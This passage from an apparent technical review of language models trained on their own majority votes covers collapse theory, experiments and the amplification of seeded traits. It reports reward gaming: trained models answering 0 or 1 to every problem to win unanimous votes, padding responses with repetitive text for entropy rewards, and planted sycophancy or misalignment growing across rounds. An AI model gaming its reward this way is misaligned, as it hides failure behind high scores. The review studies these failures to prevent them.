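[F*/F(a)]^(λ²N).

With λ = 0.1 and a starting logit of 0.5, F(a) is 0.0576 and the ratio is 1.67, so the factor is 1.67^(N/100). This is about 2 for 128 questions, 13 for 506 and 29,000 for 2,000. The last figure is only a rough indication of scale, because the equation holds only for small shifts.

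The shift has to start from something. In a perfectly balanced set it starts from sampling noise, because a few votes go one way by chance. If that noise produces a shift of size δ, the questions that lean the other way change their answers once the growth makes the shift comparable to their own leans. This gives the critical number of questions:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

Ding did not rely on a theoretical value for δ. Fits to the simulations put the logarithm of the growth factor needed for collapse at about 2.6, and this number replaces ln(1/δ). With λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, ln[F*/F(a)] is 0.514, so

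N_c ≈ 2.6 / (0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 506.

In simulations of this case, the chance of collapse reached one half at 536 questions. This agrees with the prediction partly because the fits that produced the 2.6 included the same simulations. Ding also gives a rough formula for the noise, which yields δ ≈ 0.04 in this case and a critical number of about 620 without any fitting, or about 410 with a correction that Ding calculates from the noise-free equations. So the theory predicts the right order of magnitude without fitting, but a closer estimate requires the fitted constant.

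A model that already leans slightly towards + on every question doesn't depend on noise to start the shift. Its δ is larger, so the formula gives a smaller critical number.

### What the simulations add

The simulations used real sampling and voting, with batches of 32 questions and 300 passes through the training set. At the start, the model leaned towards + on as many questions as towards −, and 80% of its majority answers were correct. Ding counted a run as collapsed if more than three quarters of the questions ended with the same majority answer.

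Above the critical number of questions, the average reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Below it, accuracy stayed near 80%. The probability of collapse rose from zero to one as the number of questions tripled or quadrupled. Near the critical number, runs with identical settings ended differently, and chance decided the outcome within about the first 100 passes.

The formula predicts that the critical number is roughly proportional to 1/λ². Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered it from 5,750 to 60, a slightly steeper drop than 1/λ², as expected because δ also depends slightly on λ. The critical number rose with starting confidence, from 189 at starting logits of 0.15 to 8,740 at logits of 1.1. Batch size had much less effect, since sixteen times as many questions per batch raised the critical number only from 355 to 765.

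When every question began outside the undecided range, none changed its majority answer in any run, even after ten times the usual training. But when the logits had size 0.3 on 30% of the questions and 2.0 on the rest, the loop collapsed, though only above about 14,700 questions. A model's average confidence can therefore hide the undecided questions that make collapse possible.

Other training choices moved the threshold without removing it. Taking sixteen samples per vote raised it to 1,557 questions. Using Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates, raised it about ninefold at the same λ.

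Ding suggests training in small chunks or starting with the questions the model is confident about, but tested neither. If training continues from one chunk to the next, though, any shift in v carries over.

Shared parameters can also protect against collapse. When a model learns something general, training on one question may strengthen its existing answers to others, whether those answers are + or −. Ding adds this effect to each logit as a term μs_iw, where s_i is +1 or −1 according to the initial lean, w here is a second shared parameter, and μ sets the effect's strength. The term moves logits out of the undecided range faster without favouring + or − overall. For λ = 0.1 and starting logits of 0.5, in theory no number of questions causes collapse once μ exceeds 0.044. In runs with up to 32,768 questions, none with μ at 0.05 or more collapsed.

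### Removing the shared direction from a small Transformer

In the simulations, Ding chose the coupling between questions. To study a network in which the coupling arises from the architecture, Ding trained small, two-layer versions of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Each input was six digits, and the right answer was + if the first three had a larger sum than the last three and − if they had a smaller one. Brief training with labels brought the networks to 82–92% accuracy, and then the majority vote of three sampled answers replaced the labels.

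One architecture used the Transformer's output directly. The other ran the Transformer twice, the second time with the two halves of the input swapped, and used the difference between the outputs as its logit. This suits the task because swapping the halves always reverses the right answer. It also removes the shared direction, because a change that raises the output equally on all inputs cancels in the difference.

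The plain networks collapsed in 190 of 252 runs. For one network at the lowest sampling temperature, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 questions, but all six did with 512 or more. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, increased the number of collapses. As in the simulations, reward went to nearly 1 and accuracy to the level of guessing.

The difference architecture never collapsed in tests with up to 2,048 questions. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding a trainable bias to the architecture's output. The strength in the table is the bias's effect on every logit, relative to a training step's average effect on the logit of the question being trained.

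| Strength of the added bias | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 168 |
| 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| 1 | 167 of 168 |
| 3 | 168 of 168 |

These runs are better evidence for the mechanism than the comparison between architectures, because the plain and difference networks also differ in the protective effect (how strongly training on one question reinforces existing answers to others). Adding the bias brings back collapse but leaves the protective effect almost unchanged, which suggests that the shared direction causes the collapse.

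### How well the initial network predicts collapse

The theory would be more useful if a developer could measure the coupling before training and use it to tell whether the loop is safe. Ding measured how far a training step on one question moves the logits of other questions, which extends the kernel described earlier to pairs of questions. A simulation then predicted the outcome from these measurements and the network's initial logits, without fitting anything to the training runs.

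Ding tested the simulation on 154 combinations of network, settings and number of questions, each with six runs. In 71% of the combinations, it correctly predicted whether more or fewer than half of the runs would collapse. A rule that always predicts collapse would have been right in 73%.

The simulation also usually underestimated collapse when it was wrong. It predicted stability in 43 combinations where the network collapsed, and made the opposite error in only one. On average it gave collapse a probability of 46%, but 71% of runs collapsed. For the most confident plain network, the theory predicted essentially no growth of a shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

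The simulation was better at ranking runs by risk. Given one collapsed and one stable run, it assigned the collapsed run the higher risk about 87% of the time. Much of that success came from identifying the networks with no shared direction. Such measurements can therefore help a developer compare designs, but a low predicted risk does not guarantee that a loop is stable.

One reason for the errors is that the coupling changes during training. In one network of the second architecture, the protective effect fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in one pass through the questions, while the shared coupling only halved. This doesn't explain the failures in the plain networks, where the coupling changed much less. For those, Ding suggests two other causes: an uneven start in small question sets, and shared patterns other than a uniform push towards + or −. Ding does not separate their effects.

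### Balanced answers can hide another collapse

If collapse means that one answer takes over, an obvious remedy is to reward the model for using both answers equally often across questions. Ding adds a bonus βH(p̄) to the training objective, where p̄ is the average probability of + in the batch and H is its entropy:

H(p̄) = −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄).

The entropy is largest at p̄ = ½. When the answers are balanced, the bonus has no effect on any logit, so the model can still become confident on individual questions. A common shift unbalances the answers, and the bonus then pushes the logits back. For small shifts it changes the growth rate from ηλ²F′ to

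ηλ²(F′ − 4β[p(1 − p)]²).

At p = ½, F′ is 1/8 and [p(1 − p)]² is 1/16, so growth stops when β reaches ½. Other values of p require a smaller β. In the simulations, a bonus of 0.5 or more prevented collapse with up to 8,192 questions, and accuracy stayed at 78% when the starting logits were 0.5. A bonus of 0.25 prevented collapse with 512 questions but not with 8,192.

Ding then used the bonus on a plain Transformer that had started at 82% accuracy. Seven of eight runs collapsed without it, two of eight with β = 0.25, and none of 24 with β of 0.5 or more. Accuracy fell to about 50% even in those 24 runs. They ended with balanced answers and logits averaging about 7 in magnitude, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence. The network had learned an arbitrary rule for dividing the inputs into + and −, and no simple feature of the input matched that rule more than 58% of the time.

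The reason is that a network has many shared directions. Some raise + on one group of questions and lower it on another, so they leave the totals even and the bonus doesn't act on them. Ding measured how strongly each shared direction responded to training in the initial network. The uniform shift responded most strongly, at 14,500, followed by others at 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300, while the average for a single question's own logit was 94. When the uniform shift was suppressed, the next strongest direction grew instead.

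Balanced counts of each answer therefore don't prove that a loop is healthy. For example, a multiple-choice model could learn to choose A for questions worded one way and C for those worded another, without changing its letter totals. The bonus can also do harm if the true answers are unevenly distributed, by pushing the model away from them.

### Letter habits in language models

Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so treating a letter habit as a shared direction is an inference, though a plausible one. A multiple-choice prompt usually ends where the next token is an option letter, so a parameter change that makes A more probable there can do so on every question, even if the options are shuffled. Ding's theory also extends to more than two answers. In simulations with three, four or six answers, collapse required slightly less growth than with two.

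Such a habit can spread only if the signals from many questions push the model in the same direction, and the signals from wrong votes often don't. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares updates based on majority votes with updates based on reference answers. On a scale where 1 means that the reward moves the model in the same direction as the reference answers would, majority voting scored 0.997, with an uncertainty interval that included 1. Its errors differed from question to question and largely cancelled. Rewarding the answer of a randomly chosen response scored 0.961, with an interval below 1. The training runs lasted only about 20 steps, so they provide little evidence about prolonged loops, where a small error shared across questions could build up. A letter habit would produce such an error because it pushes the model in the same direction on different questions.

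Some evidence suggests that letter and position preferences take this common form in existing models. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) examined which questions 24 models answered correctly and found that one of the main patterns grouped the questions by the letter of the correct option. A model's score on this pattern tracked how often the model answered D. The correct letters were almost evenly distributed, so the preference barely affected total scores.

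*One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which score answers for use in training. It identified directions in their internal representations that marked the position of the selected option, then removed them. On multiple-choice maths questions, this reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points in the model with the strongest position bias, but hardly changed it in two of the five models. Neither work follows a self-training loop, so they support only the first part of the inference, that one component can carry a letter or position preference across many questions.

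The best evidence about what happens during training comes from two experiments on ten-option MMLU-Pro questions. Besides the single-question runs described earlier, Hwang and colleagues trained on 448 sets of 2 to 64 questions, with parameters shared within each set. In sets of 64, the initially leading letter won on 68% of the questions, compared with 83% when each question had its own training run. A simulation that included the measured coupling between questions had predicted 67% before training. Its predicted shifts in the frequency of each letter also had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed shifts.

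The questions therefore did influence one another's letters. The predictions were much better than Ding's, probably because the trained adapters stayed close to their initial behaviour until the outcomes had settled, whereas the coupling in some of Ding's networks changed within one pass. Hwang and colleagues report shifts in letter frequencies, but they do not report one letter taking over a whole set.

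Hwang and Hwang (2026) did observe such takeovers in a related experiment, reported in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 questions at once. The reward for a sampled letter was the share of the other 15 samples that agreed with it, and a second term in the training objective pulled each question's letters towards equal probabilities. Some runs started from an almost completely undecided version of the model, in which the most probable letter had a probability of 10.6% on average. The same letter was the most probable on 70% of the questions, but only by a very small margin.

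Ten of these runs collapsed in the main comparisons at fixed settings. In nine, the model ended with the same most probable letter on all 64 questions, and in the tenth it did so on 92% of them. At one setting, the average probability of the leading letter stayed below 20% for 40 to 280 steps before it rose. Hwang and Hwang treat each run as a single observation because the 64 questions move together and so do not provide 64 independent results.

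The outcome was different when they trained the ordinary model without the term that equalised the letters. It became almost certain of its answers within ten steps, and its favourites included nine of the ten letters. This fits Ding's account, in which questions that start out leaning towards different answers can settle separately if they do so quickly, while undecided ones can be pushed in the same direction. But the two kinds of run differed in both training objective and starting point, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of indecision. As in the single-question runs, the preference for one letter could also be a habit of choosing a particular position.

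## Experiments with majority-vote loops

When language models train on their own majority votes, accuracy often rises before it collapses. Shafayat and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in mathematics. They trained it on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions for school students, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set that draws mainly on competition problems. They then tested it on other competition problems. For each training set, accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level, although the loop never used a reference answer. With MATH and AIME, the loop did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with reference answers.

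In training on DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with reference answers, peaked after 400–600 steps, and then fell. The peak was about 75% of the final accuracy reached with reference answers. As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting behaviour. After 1,200 steps, it wrote incoherent text and answered 1 to every problem. The model also collapsed when trained on MATH, after more than two passes through the data. A larger general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO but not on MATH.

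The reward allows this outcome because a model that gives the same answer to every problem gets unanimous votes, so every sample earns a reward of 1. If the reward were based on reference answers instead, the same strategy would earn a reward only on problems where that answer is correct.

### Better settings delay the collapse

He et al. tested whether better training settings would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much smaller general model, on about 17,000 DAPO problems and tested it on three competition sets, with 32 solutions per problem. Early in training, rewards from majority voting worked as well as or better than rewards from reference answers on all three sets. Later, the samples agreed with one another more and more, while test accuracy fell. Reward accuracy, the share of samples whose reward matches the one a reference answer would have given, also fell.

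They then varied the sampling temperature, the minibatch size, the number of samples per problem and the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Minibatch size and the number of samples strongly affected how long training stayed stable, but it eventually deteriorated under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

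He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable and that its timing depends on the starting model rather than on engineering choices. But in their own experiments, changing the settings changed when collapse occurred, which contradicts the claim about timing. The claim that collapse is inevitable fits their long runs on a large problem set, but some of their other runs, with smaller sets or different models, did not collapse during training.

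### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

He and colleagues also compared majority voting with four rewards for confidence, tuning each separately. All five concentrate a model's probability on what it already favours, as the sharpening theorem predicts, but the trained models behaved differently.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most frequent one | Slow decline |
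| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 20 tokens scores 0.12. The two entropy rewards average over tokens instead, so a model can raise them by adding text it can easily predict, especially repeated text. Majority voting has neither problem because it uses only the final answer, but for the same reason it can reinforce a model's preference for a particular final answer.

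Majority voting and self-certainty both lasted through one pass of the data without collapsing, but the self-certainty result does not carry over to other set-ups. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 maths or science problems, and self-certainty led to collapse in every combination they tried. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps of training on maths with self-certainty, but remained stable with majority voting.

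### Correct reasoning followed by the answer 0

Some collapsed models could still solve the problems. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using 16 samples for each vote and the first eight of them for the update. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. They show two of the model's responses from step 846.

One question was how to prepare a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348 from 100 g of water. The model correctly calculated that it needed 0.2 moles of sucrose, or 68.4 g, but gave 0 as its final answer. The other question was to find the maximum speed of a wheel under a torque τ₀ and a resisting torque proportional to its speed, with constant k. The model correctly derived τ₀/k but again answered 0. Both responses received a reward of 1 because all the samples gave the same answer.

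*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar response from a model trained by majority vote on maths problems. The model simplified a nested fraction to 109/33, correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142, and then gave the sum as 0.

In these examples, the locked-in preference is a content habit, a favourite number that replaces whatever answer the model has worked out. The problem is obvious from the final answers to several unrelated questions, but someone who read only the reasoning would think the model was working normally. The examples don't show how often the reasoning stays intact, and the incoherent text that Shafayat and colleagues found suggests that it sometimes doesn't. They also don't explain why one model settled on 0 and another on 1.

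Further rounds are unlikely to undo such a habit, because unanimous votes leave every advantage at zero.

### Which models last longer

Rahman and colleagues found lasting improvement under majority voting only with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematical text. It improved on both maths and science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on maths even as its reward rose.

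Rahman and colleagues then tried to prepare a Llama model for majority voting. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then finetuned it on 43,500 problems with long written reasoning. After this preparation, majority voting improved the model's accuracy. Finetuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not help, even after training on the mathematical text. They attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers before reinforcement learning begins. They tested the preparation on only one small model and only on maths.

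He et al. also found large differences between models. Reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% with a model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a finetuned version lasted longer.

They turned this observation into a measurement called the model collapse step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Accuracy can fall that low only when the samples are nearly unanimous and nearly always wrong. For example, suppose five of eight samples give the answer 0, the other three give different numbers, and all eight are wrong. The vote wrongly rewards the five but correctly gives the other three no reward, so reward accuracy is still 3/8.

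The model collapse step is meant to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with reference answers. He and colleagues tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The models that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from one pass of training with reference answers. The collapse step predicted those gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's accuracy in one attempt with its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

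With settings that hasten collapse, the seven runs took 662 steps in total. He et al. estimate that these runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs. Changing the minibatch size or the number of samples changed the step at which the models collapsed but left their ranking much the same.

The evidence is weaker than the strong correlation suggests. Three of the models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups. The measurement also requires reference answers to calculate reward accuracy, although He and colleagues describe it as needing none. A late collapse indicates that a model is a good candidate for training with reference answers, but it doesn't show that a long majority-vote loop is safe for that model.

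### Smaller problem sets are more stable

He et al. varied the number of training problems while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They drew random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each set for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training collapsed on sets of 512 or more problems but not on sets of 32 or 128. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. None of the runs with 32 problems collapsed, and all of those with 512 did.

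The result agrees with Ding's theory, in which more questions give a shared habit longer to grow before each question settles. He et al. offer a related explanation, that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour on those problems without changing its general approach. They found that after 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the model trained on 32. This is consistent with their explanation but does not test it directly.

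The boundary between 128 and 512 problems applies to this model and this kind of problem. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten passes through 919 AIME problems, or nearly 600 steps, and it was still doing as well as it would have with reference answers.

Small training sets are useful in test-time training, where the loop runs on the questions the model has to answer, without their reference answers. He et al. did this with the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, and it also improved on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set. Shafayat et al. trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The samples soon agreed on nearly every problem, so there was nothing left to learn from, and accuracy stayed high.

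Taking a majority vote over several answers from the original model gives some of the benefit of test-time training without any training. Shafayat and colleagues compared majority votes over 32 answers before and after test-time training and found small gains, though larger ones on bigger test sets. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites an earlier result with a much larger gain, in which test-time training on 500 MATH problems raised the accuracy of majority votes over 64 answers from 66.4% to 85.2%. Training that only strengthened the initial favourite on each problem could not have produced this gain, because the votes would have stayed the same.

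### Improvement after training on wrong answers

Training on one problem can improve a model's performance on another. The first evidence comes from the single-problem runs described earlier, in which He and colleagues rewarded the model for confidence rather than agreement. The outcome changed on three problems, from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's most probable answer was not. On the third, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong.

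He and colleagues then trained the model separately on each of six other problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. In every case, the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on, the same two that had become right when it trained on them directly. The model was evidently close to solving them already, so the result shows that this kind of improvement can happen but not that it is common.

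He et al. provide somewhat broader evidence from a majority-vote run on 32 DAPO problems. They selected problems on which the starting model's most frequent answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. One or two of the majority votes were correct during the first steps, and none were after 100 steps. The samples increasingly agreed on wrong answers, yet the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

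Such gains don't necessarily mean that the model reasons better. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes these methods' initial gains to learning the expected output format, which a model can learn as easily from a wrong answer as from a right one.

### How errors cancel across a batch

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), which measured how far the errors of majority votes cancel, offers a more general explanation. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, the whole batch affects its answer to each one. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so the rest of the batch mattered far more than the question's own vote. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update was still expected to raise the probability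 of a correct answer on 82% of them.

Whether the errors cancel depends on how similar they are. The paper measures the part of the majority-vote update that points away from the update reference answers would give. If R is the size of that part relative to the correct update, then

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong vote. The typical size of a question's error is s_e, and that of its correct gradient is s_g. The average alignment across different questions is ρ_e for the errors and ρ_g for the correct gradients. An alignment of zero means the vectors have no common direction.

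Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the value measured for Qwen3-4B-Base. If the errors have no common direction, R is 0.22 with 256 questions and 0.08 with 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct gradients, R is 0.35 with 256 questions and 0.31 with 2,560, and no batch size brings it below 0.30.

The paper tested this by changing the rewards for one fixed set of responses. With random errors in 20% of the rewards, the update still pointed in the correct direction. When a rule based on response length produced the same number of errors, the score for agreement with the correct direction fell from about 1 to 0.29. When the rule produced errors in 31% of the rewards, the score was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way. Majority voting's errors resembled the random ones in all five models.

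Training also improved votes on problems outside the training set. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult MATH problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many changes as repeated sampling alone would produce.

Training on reference answers still worked better, raising the accuracy of 64-sample majority votes across all 500 test problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on majority votes. Between steps 3 and 11, errors also built up slightly faster than they would have if they were independent from one step to the next. The model's uncertainty rose sharply after step 15, but the paper did not investigate this.

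The account therefore explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. It applies when a batch contains varied questions and the model makes different mistakes on them. A growing tendency to answer 0 makes the mistakes more alike, as would a habit of choosing the same answer letter, so the account no longer applies.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* recommends fresh and varied questions so that errors cancel, but He and colleagues found that training was stable on small sets repeated many times. These findings can both be right, since varied questions may give better updates early on, while votes on a small set may become unanimous before a shared habit can grow. The experiments so far don't test this explanation.

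### Taking the votes from somewhere else

If the problem comes from rewarding a model for agreeing with itself, taking the votes from a different question or a different version of the model may help. Zhang and colleagues tried both approaches, which they called Co-rewarding.

The first version uses a separate model, Qwen3-32B, to rephrase each question. The model being trained answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each becomes the pseudo-label for the other. An answer that depends on incidental details of one wording should then receive less reward.

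The second version keeps the original wording but takes the votes from a teacher, a model whose parameters are a running average of the trained model's past parameters. At the start of training, each update gives the teacher's old parameters a weight of 99% and the current model's a weight of 1%. The teacher's weight rises to 99.99% by the end of training, so the teacher follows the model more and more slowly. A third version combines rephrasing with the teacher.

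The table gives average accuracy on four maths tests, in percent, after training on 7,500 MATH problems or about 14,100 DAPO problems.

| Training set and model | Majority vote | Rephrased questions | Slow teacher | Both | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| MATH, Qwen3-4B-Base | 55.7 | 57.5 | 56.2 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.8 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 39.7 |
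| DAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| DAPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.9 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| DAPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.0 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 40.7 |

On MATH, the methods perform similarly. On DAPO, the slow teacher does much better than ordinary majority voting, and rephrasing alone does little for two of the three models. This is because, as the training curves show, rephrasing remained stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO, while the slow teacher was stable on both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rephrasing remained stable on MATH because its problems are easier to rephrase in varied ways. Rephrasing also has a more basic weakness, because a model that answers 0 to every problem also answers 0 to every rephrasing, and the two votes still agree.

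Part of the benefit of rephrasing comes from having more questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the original and rephrased MATH questions with ordinary majority voting, average accuracy was 59.8%. Exchanging the pseudo-labels raised it only to 60.3%.

A frozen teacher is an even simpler way to separate the votes from the current model. Shafayat and colleagues collected the starting model's votes once and used them as labels throughout training. Training on DAPO became much more stable and reached about the ordinary loop's peak accuracy. But the labels stay as inaccurate as the starting model was. For Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO, Zhang and colleagues got 58.5% with a frozen teacher and 61.3% with one that slowly improved.

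Selecting easier questions also helps. Shafayat and colleagues ranked the DAPO problems by agreement rate, the share of samples that matched the most frequent answer, and trained on the top third. This selection needs no reference answers. The model made three passes through this subset without collapsing and performed about as well as when it was trained on all of DAPO with reference answers. Ding's theory gives a reason to expect this, since a common push has little effect on questions where the model is already confident. But the reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues expect that longer training could still end in collapse.

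### Checking answers outside the model

Training with reference answers kept improving accuracy on DAPO after the majority-vote loop of Shafayat and colleagues had begun to fail. In the table above, reference answers also beat every label-free method on DAPO for all three models. Their advantage was smaller on the easier MATH problems, where the starting model's votes were presumably right more often.

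An outside check does not have to be perfect. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the reference answers in sets of 2,048 problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science even when 70% of the reference answers were replaced. Llama models, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did worse once half were replaced. Llama earned almost the same reward on maths however many were replaced, which suggests that it was memorising the answers.

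As in a majority-vote loop, the model produced the wrong labels in this experiment, but here the labels stayed fixed during training. A model that began to answer 0 everywhere would have lost reward on nearly every problem. This may be why fixed labels with many errors did less harm than votes that changed with the model.

He and colleagues recommend outside checks for tasks where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. In integration, for example, a program can test a proposed answer by evaluating it numerically at a few points. Their own experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Countdown solutions are also easy to check, but the model supplied the reward by judging its own solutions under a separate prompt, so the reward did not come from an outside check.

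Rewarding the model according to its own judgment worked better than rewarding confidence. At around step 200, the model began to find solutions that it wrongly judged correct. Reward accuracy fell, then recovered to above 50% while the true success rate continued to rise. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%.

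Developers with only a few reference answers can use them to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and measured accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step as on the other test sets, so stopping there preserved most of the gain. Stopping early can therefore prevent the worst outcome, but the model improves no further once its votes become unreliable.

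## Experiments with seeded traits and self-judged text

A majority vote needs answers that a program can compare, so the loops above ran on maths, science and multiple-choice questions. Many requests to language models, such as those for advice or a piece of writing, have no single final answer. A loop that trains on such text might strengthen a tone, an opinion or a habit of grammar. Some experiments found that traits like these grew and others found almost no growth, mostly because the loops were built differently.

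### Planting a trait and watching it

Roe and colleagues tested whether a trait planted in a model grew when each new model was trained on text written by the previous one. They used seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which they seeded with risky financial advice. To plant a trait, they trained the original model on a small set of examples written by another language model. The seeded model then wrote the training data for the next round.

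After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers to 12 test prompts from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. If s(M_j) is the average trait score after round j, the rise since seeding is

Δ_j = s(M_j) − s(M_seed).

A run counts as amplification if Δ_j reaches 15 or more in any round from the fourth on.

Roe and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 points to stay above the noise between runs, but the rule misses some growth. A steady rise of 10 points does not count, and a run that starts above 85 cannot count because the scale ends at 100. The rule also uses the highest score from the later rounds, so one chance spike is enough to count as growth.

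### Finetuning with restarts

The first method was supervised finetuning on answers to requests for advice, with each round restarted from the original model. Very small differences in the amount of data changed the results. When 24 examples seeded the lucky trait and each round used 30 or 40 answers, the trait grew. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Rounds with 250 or 1,000 answers kept the bliss score roughly level, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. The word "idempotent" in the paper's title refers to this behaviour and means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.

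The chance drift described earlier probably explains part of this sensitivity. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share that do in a sample has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points with 30 answers and 1.6 points with 1,000.

The results were different for hopelessness, on which the original Qwen3-4B model scored about 2. Some restarted runs reached 83 or more, but runs with slightly different numbers of seed examples fell back to the starting level.

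The second method replaced chat answers with documents, to imitate training on web text. The model received an opening, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and continued it. Roe and colleagues tested three traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, again restarting each round. The trait was amplified in 12 of 270 runs (about 4%): five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the examples they examined most closely, the trait grew with 30 documents per round and stayed level or faded with 50.

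They also ran the document loop on Qwen3-4B-Instruct without restarts and found no significant amplification, so carrying the parameters forward is not enough to make a trait grow.

### Why continued preference training amplifies

The third method was DPO. The chosen response in each pair always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, with no judge comparing them. This setup represented users who keep preferring the newest version. Each round used 40 to 160 pairs and continued training the previous round's model.

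In this set-up, the lucky trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per round, and in some runs it reached an extreme level by the end. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Models from the early rounds scored very close to the original model, so the growth began from a lead that was barely visible in the scores.

When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly changed little. The one exception used a learning rate that never fell and a much larger dataset, but its score stopped rising after the second round.

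A simplified calculation shows why restarting matters so much here. Suppose each response either has the trait or lacks it. A pair pushes the trait up if only the chosen response has it and down if only the rejected response has it. If the shares of chosen and rejected responses with the trait are p_c and p_r, the average push at the start of a round is proportional to

p_c(1 − p_r) − p_r(1 − p_c) = p_c − p_r.

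Suppose the original model shows the trait in 10% of responses and the seeded model in 20%, and each round raises the trait's log-odds by four times p_c − p_r. The two loops then develop as follows:

| Round after seeding | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing from the last model | 20% | 27% | 43% | 73% |
| Restarting from the original | 20% | 14% | 12% | 11% |

In the continued loop, each round's gain adds to the last and widens the gap that drives the next gain. In the restarted loop, every round has to rebuild the trait from 10%, and a round of this strength is too weak to do that. A stronger round could, which may be why the exception needed more data and a constant learning rate. Even then, one round can raise the original model's trait rate by only a limited amount, because p_c − p_r can't exceed 1.

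The lucky trait still grew reliably when Roe and colleagues took the rejected responses from the model two rounds back instead of the original model. This type of loop only needs the newer model to show slightly more of the trait than the older one.

### The cost in coherence

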